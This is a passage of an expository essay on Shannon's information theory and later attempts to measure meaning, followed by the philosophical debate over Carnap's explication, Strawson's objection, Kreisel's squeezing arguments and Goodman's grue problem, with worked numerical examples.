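Real channels introduce errors. Shannon considered one that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and flips one digit in a hundred at random. It transmits fewer than 990 bits of information a second, because the receiver doesn't know *which* digits are wrong. If we counted only the correct digits, a channel so noisy that half its digits are wrong would still transmit 500 bits a second, even though the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin.

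Shannon instead subtracted the uncertainty that remains about what was sent after the signal arrives. In modern notation, if $X$ is the digit sent and $Y$ the digit received, the *mutual information* is

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Before anything arrives, the uncertainty $H(X)$ is 1 bit. After a 0 arrives, the probability that the sender sent 0 is 0.99 and the probability of a 1 is 0.01, which leaves

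$$H(X\mid Y) = -(0.99\log_2 0.99 + 0.01\log_2 0.01) \approx 0.081 \text{ bits.}$$

So 0.919 bits get through per digit, or 919 bits a second. For the channel that is wrong half the time, the calculation gives $1 - 1 = 0$, as it should. Some alignment researchers have since cited mutual information as an example of the kind of definition their field needs.

The *capacity* of a channel is the largest mutual information that any source can achieve over it, and for this channel it is 919 bits a second. The obvious way to reduce errors is repetition. If the sender sends each digit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, but only 333 digits of the message get through each second. Sending each digit five times reduces the error rate to about 1 in 100,000 and the speed to 200 digits a second. With repetition, the speed approaches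 zero as the error rate does. Shannon proved that other codes can avoid this tradeoff. At any speed below capacity, some code makes errors as rare as one likes, and above capacity no code can. He proved this without finding the code, by showing that codes chosen at random have a small error rate on average, so at least one of them must have a small error rate. Good codes usually work on long blocks of text, which causes delay.

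These theorems hold for every kind of message because they depend only on probabilities. An engineer can turn speech, pictures or text into bits and protect them against noise without considering what they mean. If the measure had depended on meaning, somebody would have had to work out the meaning of every possible message before designing the line. Shannon's colleague Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, judged that the theory had shed about as much light on the communication engineer's problem as anyone could. The theory also spread to neighbouring problems such as cryptography, where Shannon used it to define perfect secrecy.

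### Weaver's hopes and Shannon's doubts

The mathematician Warren Weaver wrote the best-known commentary on the theory. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, divided the problems of communication into three levels:

- Level A, the technical problem, is how accurately a system can transmit symbols.
- Level B, the semantic problem, is how precisely the symbols convey the intended meaning.
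- Level C, the effectiveness problem, is whether the meaning affects the receiver's conduct in the way the sender wanted.

Weaver said that Shannon's theory addresses level A, the technical problem of transmitting symbols accurately. If the only two possible messages are the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes", choosing either one involves one bit. He compared the theory to a discreet telegraph clerk who ignores whether a telegram is sad, joyful or embarrassing.

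But he also believed that the theory would help a great deal with the other two levels. He was partly right, because symbols that don't arrive can't convey a meaning, so the limits at level A also apply to B and C. The rest of his argument is mostly analogy. Weaver imagined adding a "semantic receiver" to Shannon's diagram of a communication system, along with a source of "semantic noise" that distorts meanings, and he expected such additions to be minor. He suggested that an audience, like a wire, has a capacity, and that a speaker who exceeds it causes general confusion. That may well be true, but Weaver didn't define an audience's capacity, which a theorem would require. He hoped that Shannon's work had prepared the way for "a real theory of meaning".

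Other people applied the theory less carefully, and Shannon became uneasy. Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes Shannon's 1956 editorial "The Bandwagon", in which he warned that information theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" and had "certainly been sold, if not oversold". Shannon wrote that the theory was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics or other social sciences.

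Shannon also had doubts about the word "information". In a short 1953 paper on the lattice theory of information, he wrote that entropy "can hardly be said to represent the actual information", because two sources can have the same entropy and be unrelated. A coin toss in London and one in Paris each carry one bit, but knowing the first result doesn't help you guess the second. *New fundamental limits incorporating logical reasoning into Shannon’s information theory* (Lastras, Lenchner and colleagues, 2026) quotes his remark about entropy in support of its own extension of his theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* quotes another of his cautions, that it is "hardly to be expected that a single concept of information" would serve every application. So Shannon didn't claim that entropy captured the whole informal notion of information, only a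 part that engineers could use, and he expected other people to need other parts.

### Measuring what a sentence rules out

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, went after one of those other parts, the content of a sentence. Their idea was that a sentence is informative if it rules out many possibilities. They gave each sentence $s$ a *logical probability* $m(s)$, which in the simplest case is the share of possible cases in which the sentence is true, and defined its information as

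$$\mathrm{inf}(s) = -\log_2 m(s).$$

This looks like Shannon's formula, but the probability has a different origin. Shannon's engineer counts how often people send a message. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's probability comes from the structure of the language and applies to a sentence that nobody has ever used. With two propositions, "it is raining" and "it is cold", there are four possible cases, and the measure gives:

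| Sentence | Cases in which it is true | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining or it is not raining | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| If it is raining, it is cold | 3 of 4 | 0.415 |
| It is raining | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| It is raining and cold | 1 of 4 | 2 |
| It is raining and it is not raining | 0 of 4 | infinite |

The first four rows are reasonable, but the last is notorious. A contradiction rules out every case, so it carries infinitely many bits, more than any sentence that could be true. Carnap and Bar-Hillel noticed this and accepted it because a contradiction asserts too much to be true. Their position is consistent and follows from treating information as what a sentence rules out, but a contradiction doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The first row also has a drawback. Every truth of logic carries zero information by this measure, yet people learn a lot from proofs.

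In 2004 the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that the trouble came from ignoring truth. He held that a false sentence isn't information, and he measured how informative a sentence is by its distance $\theta$ from the actual situation. This distance runs from $-1$ for a contradiction, through 0 for a complete and accurate description, to $+1$ for a sentence that is true in every case. The degree of informativeness is $1 - \theta^2$. If it is raining and not cold, then "it is raining" is true but fits two of the four possible cases, so $\theta = 0.5$ and it scores 0.75. "It is raining or cold" fits three cases and scores about 0.44. Contradictions and logical truths both score zero.

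This avoids the embarrassing result, but nobody can calculate the score without already knowing the weather. The measure may be a good account of what people mean when they call something informative. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe a forecast, and a telegraph engineer couldn't use it at all, because engineers can't check whether the telegrams are true.

### Communication with a goal

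Level C has had a more mathematical treatment. Weaver had pointed out that more talk can't completely settle whether a listener has understood. If Mr Y asks "Do you now understand me?" and Mr X replies "Certainly, I do", Mr X may not have understood the question. In 2008 two computer scientists, Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan, proposed judging communication by whether it achieves a goal, and they later developed this into a general theory with Oded Goldreich.

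Suppose someone wants to print a page on a printer whose commands nobody has explained. They can try one set of commands after another and look in the tray. Juba and Sudan showed that a strategy like this works very generally if two conditions hold. The other party must be helpful, meaning that *some* way of talking to it would achieve the goal, and the user must have a reliable way to tell whether things are going well. The user can then run through all possible programs in order, much as Turing's numbering of machines allows, and drop each one when the check shows that it isn't working. In their original case, the user wants the answer to a hard computational problem from a far more powerful machine and can verify the answers by questioning the machine further.

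This process can be slow. If the other party responds only to a password of $k$ binary digits, the user may have to try all $2^k$ possible passwords. So the theorem mostly shows that two parties without a common language *can* reach an understanding, and is less useful as a method. It also replaces meaning with success at a goal that somebody can check. That is enough for printing a page, since the user can look in the printer's tray, but a person who wants to know whether a friend has understood a poem has no comparable check.

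### A receiver that can reason

Other researchers have stayed closer to Shannon. Many start from his work on lossy coding, which concerns how few bits a sender needs if the receiver will accept an imperfect copy, and they count a copy as good if it preserves the meaning. They therefore need a measure of how far apart two meanings are, and finding one is a large part of the original difficulty. *Breaking through the classical Shannon entropy limit* (2025) concedes that semantic information theory has not yet had the kind of impact that the classical theory has had.

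Lastras and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, instead gave the receiver the ability to make logical deductions. Shannon had come across an extreme case of a receiver that can work things out for itself. A machine that calculates the digits of π has zero entropy as a source, so nobody has to transmit the digits, since a second machine at the other end could calculate them too. Lastras and colleagues wanted to know how much a receiver's reasoning saves in general. In their model:

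- Alice, the sender, knows a sentence $S$.
- Bob, the receiver, knows a sentence $R$.
- The *query* $Q$ is a sentence that Alice wants Bob to be able to prove.

In the main case, $Q$ follows from $S$, and $R$ follows from $Q$, so Alice knows everything Bob knows. They agree on a code before they learn any of the sentences.

The mathematics replaces each sentence with the set of *models*, or possible cases, in which it is true, much as Carnap and Bar-Hillel did. Wording then makes no difference, because logically equivalent sentences have the same set. One sentence implies another if its set lies inside the other's. Alice must therefore give Bob a set that lies inside the set for $Q$ and contains the set for $S$. The first condition lets him prove $Q$, and the second ensures that he ends up believing nothing beyond what Alice knows.

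Suppose Alice knows that it is raining and cold, Bob knows nothing, and the query is "it is raining or cold". Alice could send exactly what she knows, or exactly the query. She could also send "it is raining", which follows from what she knows and implies the query. This choice saves bits because Alice and Bob can agree beforehand on a short list of sentences that each work for many combinations of $S$ and $Q$. Alice then has to send only a position on the list.

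Let $p_s$, $p_q$ and $p_r$ be the average shares of all models in which $S$, $Q$ and $R$ are true. The main theorem gives the fewest bits Alice can send on average, divided by the number of models, as $\Lambda(p_s,\; p_r - p_q)$, where

$$\Lambda(a,b) = a\log_2\!\left(\frac{a+b}{a}\right) + b\log_2\!\left(\frac{a+b}{b}\right).$$

The formula makes sense if we sort the models by what Bob must do with them. He must keep the models that fit what Alice knows, a share $a = p_s$. He must rule out the models that he considers possible but that make the query false, a share $b = p_r - p_q$. He may keep or rule out the models that fit $Q$ but not $S$, and he has already ruled out those that don't fit $R$. Only the first two groups matter, and $\Lambda(a,b)$ is their total share, $a+b$, times the Shannon entropy of a choice with probabilities $a/(a+b)$ and $b/(a+b)$. Here entropy measures uncertainty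 about models, whereas Shannon's engineer would use it to measure uncertainty about words.

Take $p_s = 0.15$, $p_q = 0.5$ and $p_r = 1$, so that Bob starts out knowing nothing. The limit is

$$\Lambda(0.15, 0.5) = 0.15\log_2\frac{0.65}{0.15} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.65}{0.5} \approx 0.507.$$

Ten yes-or-no propositions have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ models, which gives the following totals if we ignore a small overhead:

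| What Alice sends | Bits per model | Bits for 1,024 models |
|---|---|---|
| A well-chosen sentence between $S$ and $Q$ | 0.507 | 519 |
| Everything she knows, $S$ | 0.610 | 624 |
| Exactly the query, $Q$ | 1 | 1,024 |

The query is the weakest of the three but takes the most bits to send, because it is true in half of the models, and picking out an arbitrary half takes a full yes or no for each model. The shortest message also tells Bob more than he needs. With the best code, his final set holds about 23 per cent of the models, whereas the query's holds 50 per cent, so he can prove further things that Alice did not set out to tell him. Lastras and colleagues call this the "Less is More" paradox and point out that it could be a security problem.

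It is also surprising that Alice need not know what Bob knows. In this version she wants him to be able to prove everything she can, so $Q$ is the same as $S$. They agree on a way to sort all possible sets into numbered bins, and exchange the sizes of their sets so that they can choose the right number of bins. Alice then sends the number of the bin that contains her set. Bob looks in that bin for a set that fits inside his own, and almost always finds only one. When messages in both directions are counted, the limit is the same as if Alice had known $R$.

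The theorem's two halves are not equally general. A code that comes close to the limit exists for any probabilities, as long as the sentences imply one another in the right order. *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023), a longer account of the theory, contains the full proof. The claim that no code can do better requires each model to fall inside or outside the sets independently of the others, as if by the toss of a weighted coin. (It also requires that Bob's choice of wording reveal nothing more about what Alice knows.) Ordinary sentences don't pick out models at random like this. With thirty propositions there are about a billion models, and the formula gives over 500 million bits for the example above. But if the query is "the seventh proposition is true", which also holds in half of the models, Alice can send it in a few bits. The limit applies to typical sets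 of models, and the sentences people care about probably correspond to very atypical ones.

The experiments also used random sets. For each setting, Lastras and colleagues generated 1,000 cases with ten propositions. In one group of settings, Alice and Bob both knew $R$, with $p_r = 0.5$ and $p_s = 0.075$, and the query varied. In the other, Alice didn't know $R$ and wanted Bob to be able to prove everything she could. For comparison, they wrote each sentence in a compact form and compressed it with standard programs such as gzip. They gave these programs an advantage by letting them compress all 1,000 cases together, while their own methods took one case at a time. The new methods still needed several times fewer bits, in a field where an improvement of a few per cent is often considered significant. As they acknowledge, part of this gain comes from solving an easier problem, since gzip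 has to reproduce the whole sentence.

Their practical methods reach the limit only in special cases. In the method for queries, Alice and Bob first generate the same rows of random binary digits, with one digit for each model. Alice finds a combination of rows that has a 1 for every model Bob must keep and a 0 for every model he must rule out, and tells him which rows to combine. This takes about one bit for each model he must keep or rule out. In the worked example, that comes to 0.65 bits per model, more than the 0.610 needed to send everything Alice knows. In the experiments, Lastras and colleagues therefore sent a set directly wherever that took fewer bits.

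Lastras and colleagues also tried a variation in which Bob is wrong, so that no model fits both his sentence and Alice's. IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?* reports that correcting him takes more bits than informing somebody who is merely ignorant, and that the ratio between the two grows to infinity as his opinions become more specific. The ratio does grow to infinity, but only because the bits needed to inform an ignorant Bob fall to zero, since with so specific a sentence he already knows nearly everything Alice does. With $p_s = 0.1$, correcting a mistaken Bob takes about 0.36 bits per model at $p_r = 0.5$, rising to about 0.45 as $p_r$ falls towards 0.1. The researchers call their model of error an unrealistic cartoon, so it is weak evidence about arguments between real people.

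This theory also narrows its question. It covers only logical deduction, not guesses, analogies or evidence that makes something merely likely. It also requires a finite number of models. Lastras and colleagues chose that restriction to get the simplest theory that was still interesting, and they hope to remove it. For now, it rules out most of mathematics, including any theory of all the whole numbers. With finitely many models, Bob can in principle check them one by one. But Church and Turing proved that in first-order logic generally, no method can always decide whether one statement follows from others, so a theory for that case would have to deal with receivers who sometimes can't tell what they have learned. Even in the finite case, the theory doesn't limit how long Bob spends thinking.

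### Whether the theory was ever without meaning

All of these theories assume that Shannon left meaning out and that it has to be added back. Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, thinks a good deal of it was there from the start. He points to Turing, who developed similar mathematics at Bletchley Park during the war while trying to read German messages. Turing wanted to know how strongly a piece of evidence supported one hypothesis over another. He and his colleague Jack Good measured this by the logarithm of how much the evidence changes a probability.

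Isaac proposes that the meaning of an event $e$ is the full list of these changes:

$$\left\langle \log_2\frac{P(e_1\mid e)}{P(e_1)},\; \log_2\frac{P(e_2\mid e)}{P(e_2)},\; \dots \right\rangle$$

If smoke makes fire 32 times as likely, the entry for fire is 5. If it makes a thunderstorm half as likely, the entry for thunderstorms is $-1$. Shannon's mutual information, which measures how much a signal reveals, is an average of such entries. On the noisy channel above, receiving a 0 gives an entry of about 0.99 for "the sender sent 0" and about $-5.64$ for "the sender sent 1". Weighting these by their probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and adding them gives 0.919 again. The separate entries also show which messages the signal makes more or less likely, and the average leaves this out.

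Isaac offers this as an account of *natural* meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire, as distinct from the conventional meaning of words. He thinks it also helps with words, though, and cites experiments by John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy, who built such lists from how often words occur near each other in a large collection of text. They tested the lists on tasks such as the synonym questions in an English exam for foreign students. Of the options they compared, lists with every negative entry replaced by zero did best. The unaltered lists did worst, which is a little awkward for Isaac because those are the ones his theory describes. Bullinaria and Levy claimed to have extracted only some aspects of word meaning.

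Even so, Isaac seems right that the probabilities in Shannon's theory contain more than the entropy does, though they don't capture a message's conventional meaning. Suppose travellers always telegraph "arrived safely", even when they have broken a leg. The telegram then has almost no natural meaning about the traveller's health, because it changes no probabilities. Its conventional meaning is unchanged, and in some cases the telegram is false. To explain this, a theory needs something besides correlations, such as the rules of English.

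The philosopher Stephen Mann raised a different objection in 2023, denying that Shannon had called the meanings of *signals* irrelevant. Shannon's remark was about messages, and a signal does stand for something in his theory. In the four-letter code, 110 stands for C, and a receiver who decodes it as D has made a mistake. This is a fair correction to the way people often quote Shannon, but it concerns the link between the signal and the letter. Shannon's theory still excludes whatever the letter C itself refers to.

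## Whether a replacement answers the question: the debate from 1945

Shannon explained what he wanted the word "information" for, so it would be unfair to fault his theory for not helping to interpret poems. Usually it is less clear whether someone who replaces a vague notion with an exact one has answered the old question or has answered a different one and kept the old word. Rudolf Carnap, who later worked with Bar-Hillel on the content of sentences, counted such replacements among the most important tasks of logic. Philosophers have argued ever since about what these replacements achieve.

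### Carnap's four requirements

Carnap introduced the term *explication* in a 1945 article on probability. In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947) he described it as making a vague concept more exact, or rather "replacing it by a newly constructed, more exact concept". He called the informal notion the *explicandum* and its replacement the *explicatum*. Explication begins in ordinary language, because people first have to agree on which use of a word they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* gives the example of Alfred Tarski's definition of truth, which covers true sentences but not true friends.

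In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) Carnap listed four requirements for the replacement:

1. *Similarity.* In most cases where people have used the old concept, they can use the new one. Carnap didn't ask for a close match and wrote that "considerable differences are permitted".
2. *Exactness.* Explicit rules, such as a definition, settle how to use the new concept and connect it with other scientific concepts.
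3. *Fruitfulness.* People can use the new concept to state many general laws or prove many theorems.
4. *Simplicity.* The new concept is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

People once counted whales as fish. Zoologists constructed a narrower concept because it let them state more laws, and Carnap called it *Piscis* to distinguish it from the everyday one. Temperature is another of his examples. In most cases the thing that feels warmer also has the higher temperature, a thermometer supplies an exact rule, and temperature appears in simple laws such as the one relating it to the pressure and volume of a gas. An explication can therefore narrow a concept, as with fish, but it can also add information, as temperature does by specifying how much warmer one thing is than another.

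Carnap thought that no explicatum is the correct one. We can ask only whether an explicatum is good enough for some purpose, and someone with a different purpose may need a different one.

### Strawson's objection

In 1963 the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that this method doesn't help with the problems philosophers usually have. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. To lay down rules for a scientific concept, he wrote, "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject".

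In one of Strawson's examples, a plate feels warm to one person and cold to another. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and neither person seems to be mistaken, so it looks as if the plate has no such property. If we switch to temperature, the puzzle can't arise, because a person who misjudges a temperature is wrong. But replacing the concept doesn't show where the argument about warmth went wrong. To solve the puzzle, someone has to find the faulty step and explain why it seemed sound. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, argues that this was Strawson's real point, and that it is more careful than the slogan about changing the subject.

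Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some of them. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The analogy is flawed, as Maher (2007) points out in *Explication Defended*, because the bacteriologist never had a problem about pocketknives, whereas Strawson's puzzled person wants to know how the pocketknife works. Carnap also argued that many old puzzles come from the vagueness of ordinary language and vanish once people speak exactly. That may be true of some of them, but showing it for the plate would require explaining which vagueness misled us and how, which is what Strawson was asking for.

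Maher has a better defence. He argues that an exact concept can help with a question about a vague one in three ways. Trying to state the question exactly may reveal that it was incomplete. If the two concepts agree in the cases we can check, they probably also agree in the case we are asking about. And we may be able to translate a proof about the exact concept back into an argument in ordinary words.

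Maher's example is a principle of the French philosopher Jean Nicod, that a law of the form "all F are G" becomes more probable when someone finds an F that is G. Finding a black raven, for instance, should make it more probable that all ravens are black. When Maher tried to define this exactly, he found that whether the law becomes more probable depends on what the observer already knows, which Nicod hadn't specified. He then proved that for his own exact concept the principle is false when the observer has no background knowledge.

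The result sounds wrong, but we can explain it in ordinary terms, much as Turing's wartime colleague Jack Good had done. Someone who has never heard of ravens might think it 90 per cent likely that there are none, 5 per cent likely that they exist and are all black, and 5 per cent likely that they exist and half of them are black. Logicians count "all ravens are black" as true if there are no ravens, so its probability starts at 95 per cent. Then this person sees a black raven. This rules out a world without ravens, and it is twice as likely to happen if all ravens are black as if half are. The sighting therefore lowers the probability that all ravens are black to $0.05/(0.05 + 0.025)$, or about 67 per cent. This argument doesn't change the subject, because it uses the ordinary idea of one thing making another more probable.

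Pinder notes that this kind of defence works only if people keep using the old concept alongside the new one. He calls this partial explication, as opposed to full explication, in which the new concept replaces the old one. So Strawson was right about full explication when the question was about the old concept and the new concept no longer gives rise to the puzzle.

The dispute now continues under the name *conceptual engineering*, the deliberate revision of concepts. Brun (2015) describes explication as re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes. Astronomers did this to "planet" in 2006, after finding Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto. Under the new definition, neither is a planet. Someone who wanted to know what people had always meant by "planet" would learn little from this definition, but it gave astronomers the principled way they wanted to classify what they were finding.

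Pinder's own example is knowledge. A vivid dream can be just like waking life, so it seems that I can't know I'm sitting in a chair. Suppose a philosopher now replaces "knowledge" with "true belief formed by a reliable process", under which I do know. Pinder distinguishes three things the philosopher might want:

- To find out why the argument about dreams seemed sound. The replacement changes the subject, because it gives no explanation of that.
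- To understand the thing in the world that we call knowledge. The philosopher then needs evidence that the new concept still picks out the same thing.
- To classify the various states people's minds can be in towards the facts. The replacement is a fair move, since the old concept was only a first attempt at a classification.

This seems a sensible way to settle most of these disputes, but people have to say what they wanted, and they often don't know.

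Similarity is partly a matter of fact, so one can also test it. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach, whose work Pinder discusses, did this for a measure of how well a hypothesis $h$ explains evidence $e$:

$$\mathcal{E}(e,h) = \frac{P(h\mid e) - P(h\mid \text{not } e)}{P(h\mid e) + P(h\mid \text{not } e)}$$

He told people what two urns contained, drew balls from one of them without saying which, and asked after each draw how well "the balls come from urn A" and "the balls come from urn B" explained the results. On average, his formula came closer to their answers than any rival formula he tested. The evidence is limited, since explaining a run of black and white balls is much simpler than explaining a war.

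### Proving that a definition fits

Georg Kreisel, a logician at Stanford, thought that philosophers gave up too easily on informal notions. In a 1965 talk in London, published in 1967, he argued that one can sometimes *prove* that an informal notion and a formal definition apply to the same things. His best-known example is logical validity. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) traces how he compared this to "philosophical proof".

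Informally, a sentence of first-order logic is valid if it is true in every *structure*, which means whatever things we are talking about and whatever the names and predicates stand for. "Everything is red or something isn't red" is valid. It stays true, for example, if we talk about numbers and replace "red" with "even". Logicians have two exact concepts close to this one. A sentence is *derivable* if someone can prove it from the standard rules of logic, and *set-valid* if it is true in every structure whose things form a set, in the technical sense of set theory. Some collections are too big to be sets, including the collection of all sets. So a sentence might conceivably be true in every set-sized structure and false in a bigger one, and then set-validity would be the wrong definition of validity.

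Kreisel's argument excludes this in three steps:

1. Every derivable sentence is valid, because each rule of logic leads from truths to truths in any structure whatever.
2. Every valid sentence is set-valid, because a sentence that is true in all structures is true in the set-sized ones.
3. Every set-valid sentence is derivable. This is Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929.

Together, the steps show that the three concepts apply to exactly the same sentences. Philosophers call this a *squeezing argument* because the informal notion lies between two exact ones, and the theorem in the third step shows that those two coincide.

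Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, gives a version that assumes even less about sets. He replaces the second step with the claim that an argument's form isn't valid if we can reinterpret the argument to be about whole numbers and get true premises and a false conclusion. For example, "Some dogs are brown, some brown things are cats, so some dogs are cats" has the same form as "some even numbers are multiples of three, some multiples of three are odd, so some even numbers are odd". Six and nine make the premises true, and the conclusion is false. The completeness theorem also implies that any first-order argument with no counterexample of this kind has a proof, so the squeeze works as before.

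The method needs a theorem, and for most vague notions there isn't one. Every man over seven feet is tall and no man under five feet is, but many men are between those heights, and no theorem can change that. The method also needs people to accept the two steps that connect the informal notion with the exact ones. The mathematician Timothy Chow stresses in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* (2016) that this part of the argument isn't mathematics.

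Smith adds that the informal notion must already be fairly precise. People's first ideas about what follows from what are jumbled. Classical logicians say that any conclusion follows from a contradiction, because a contradiction is never true, and that "the cup contains H₂O" doesn't follow from "the cup contains water", because "water" isn't a logical word. Other logicians would reject the first claim, since the conclusion may have nothing to do with the premises. Somebody has to make these choices before Kreisel's argument can start. Kreisel would probably have agreed, since he had mathematicians' notion of validity in mind. He wrote that people know more about validity after such a proof, "but that doesn't mean that *Val* was vague before", where *Val* is his symbol for the informal notion.

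In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), Smith argues that the Church–Turing thesis has a similar proof. It is easy to show that people can calculate any recursive function by following rules. The hard part is finding an exact condition that everything calculable must meet and that only recursive functions do meet. Turing's analysis almost supplies one, but Smith thinks it is too strict because Turing's person works on a strip of paper whose shape never changes, whereas real people insert extra sheets and throw away old ones. The condition has to allow for these changes. Gurevich's postulates are another attempt at such a condition.

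### Faithful definitions and useful ones

A definition that matches an informal notion perfectly might not be useful. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that two of Carnap's requirements, similarity and fruitfulness, are in tension. A definition has to be close enough to the informal notion to be a definition of it, but it is useful only if it reveals something the informal notion didn't, which they argue requires the two to differ. They call this the *paradox of adequate formalization*. It is related to an older puzzle about the work of the philosopher G. E. Moore, that an analysis can't be informative if it says exactly the same as the original, or correct if it says something else.

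They illustrate the useful side with simple prediction formulas. The economist Orley Ashenfelter predicts the later price of a young red Bordeaux from the summer's temperature, the rain at harvest and the rain in the previous winter. His formula predicts much better than the current prices of young wines, which largely reflect the opinions of experts who taste them. It has very little to do with what a wine lover means by a good wine. It is also safe from Goodhart's law in one respect, because vineyards can't control the weather.

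"Paradox" seems too strong, though. As far as anyone can tell, Turing's definition picks out exactly the calculable functions, yet it led to the universal machine and to the proof that no method solves Hilbert's problem. These results came from proving theorems about the definition, which nobody could do with the informal notion, and they didn't require changing which functions count as calculable. Dutilh Novaes and Reck might reply that they mean a mismatch in what the two concepts can be used to show. That would conflict much less with similarity, because two concepts can apply to the same things even if only one is easy to reason with.

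For most notions the match is worse, and each gain in exactness leaves something out. Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace the idea of deductive argument through ancient Greece. In the debates at Plato's Academy, people argued by analogy and example as well as by deduction. Aristotle defined a *syllogismos* as an argument whose conclusion follows by necessity, which excluded analogies and examples. His formal system then covered only arguments with two premises in a few fixed forms such as "all A are B" and "no A is B". First-order logic has since recovered many of the deductions that his system left out, but not the analogies.

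In 1962 Thomas Kuhn made the broader point that a new theory may abandon questions its predecessor answered, as Lavoisier's chemistry abandoned the question of why metals are so alike. Philosophers now call this "Kuhn loss". Kuhn thought that scientists rarely accept a new theory unless it promises to keep most of the old one's ability to solve problems, so he didn't conclude that scientific progress is an illusion. But he also thought that scientists tend not to notice what has been lost, partly because supporters of the new theory write the textbooks.

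Turing and Shannon left some questions unanswered, but unlike Lavoisier, they didn't discard any existing answers. Nobody before 1936 had an exact account of when two procedures are the same, and nobody before 1948 had a working theory of how much meaning a telegram carries.

### Carnap's inductive logic and "grue"

Carnap devoted much of his later career to an explication of his own. In 1950 he distinguished two things people call probability. One is how often something happens in the long run. The other is how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Carnap wanted to define this support by logic alone, so that anyone with the same evidence and hypothesis would calculate the same number.

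A tiny world with two emeralds, each either green or blue, shows how the definition works. It has four possible cases. The obvious choice is to give each case the same probability, but then nobody can learn anything, because the second emerald is as likely to be blue as green whatever the first one looks like. Carnap instead gave equal probability to each *number* of green emeralds (none, one or two) and divided it among the cases with that number:

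| First emerald | Second emerald | Equal cases | Carnap's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | green | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| green | blue | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| blue | green | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| blue | blue | 1/4 | 1/3 |

If the first emerald is green, the probability that the second is green too is now

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/6} = \frac{2}{3},$$

up from one half. More generally, if $s$ of the first $n$ emeralds are green, the next one is green with probability $(s+1)/(n+2)$. After 99 green emeralds out of 99, that is 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

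This definition is exact and simple, and it gives sensible answers about the next emerald, but it can give a well-supported law a probability near zero. If there are $N$ emeralds in all and the first $n$ are green, the probability that all of them are green is $(n+1)/(N+1)$. If the first 999 of a million emeralds are green, that is about 0.1%, and in an infinite world it is always zero. Carnap replied that in practice only the next few cases matter, and that people who rely on a law don't need it to hold everywhere and forever. This is reasonable for an engineer building a bridge, but it differs greatly from how scientists talk about well-supported laws.

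Logic doesn't seem to pick out this definition, either. In 1952 Carnap described a whole range of them, in which the probability for the next emerald is

$$\frac{s + \lambda/2}{n + \lambda}$$

and $\lambda$ is a number that we have to choose. Setting $\lambda = 2$ gives his earlier rule. With $\lambda = 100$, the same 99 green emeralds make the next one green with a probability of only 75 per cent.

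The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a deeper problem. He first published it in 1946, using marbles, and his famous version with emeralds appeared in 1955. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before a chosen date, say the start of 2050, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Suppose people have examined 99 emeralds, all before that date and all green. Then all 99 are also grue. The problem is what colour to predict for the next emerald if nobody examines it until after that date.

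- If we apply Carnap's rule to "green", the next emerald is green with probability 100/101.
- If we apply the same rule to "grue", the next emerald is grue with probability 100/101. Since nobody examines it before 2050, that means it is blue.

The evidence and the rule are the same both times, and the answers are 99 per cent green and 99 per cent blue.

Carnap objected, in effect, that "grue" is an artificial word with a date in it, and he wanted to apply his rule only to purely qualitative words. Goodman replied by defining a partner for "grue". A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before 2050 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the artificial word with a date in it. The two languages are symmetrical, so we can't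 choose between them by their logical form.

Hardly anyone doubts that we should expect the next emerald to be green, but logic alone doesn't justify this expectation. Goodman thought that "green" is better because people have long used it successfully in predictions. Carnap later built into his system assumptions about how similar the colours are. Either way, the calculation needs something besides the evidence, the hypothesis and the rules of logic, so Carnap failed in his 1950 aim of using only those three.

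But Carnap's work on confirmation had a lasting success. He separated two meanings of "the evidence confirms the hypothesis". It can mean that the evidence makes the hypothesis *probable*, so that $P(H\mid E)$ is above some threshold, or that the evidence makes the hypothesis *more probable* than before, so that $P(H\mid E) > P(H)$. A positive test for a rare disease may raise the probability that the patient has it from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent, which confirms the diagnosis in the second sense but not the first.

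Anyone who mixes up the two senses can show that everything confirms everything. Suppose the streets are wet. The hypothesis "the streets are wet and the Moon is made of cheese" implies that they are wet, so the evidence confirms it. If evidence confirms a hypothesis, it should also confirm whatever follows from that hypothesis, so wet streets confirm that the Moon is made of cheese. The first step is right only if "confirms" means "makes more probable", and the second only if it means "makes probable". Carnap admitted in 1962 that he had sometimes confused the two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this explication among the success stories of the philosophy of science. It doesn't depend on finding the one correct measure, and most philosophers who use it today let people start from different probabilities.

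### Three kinds of success

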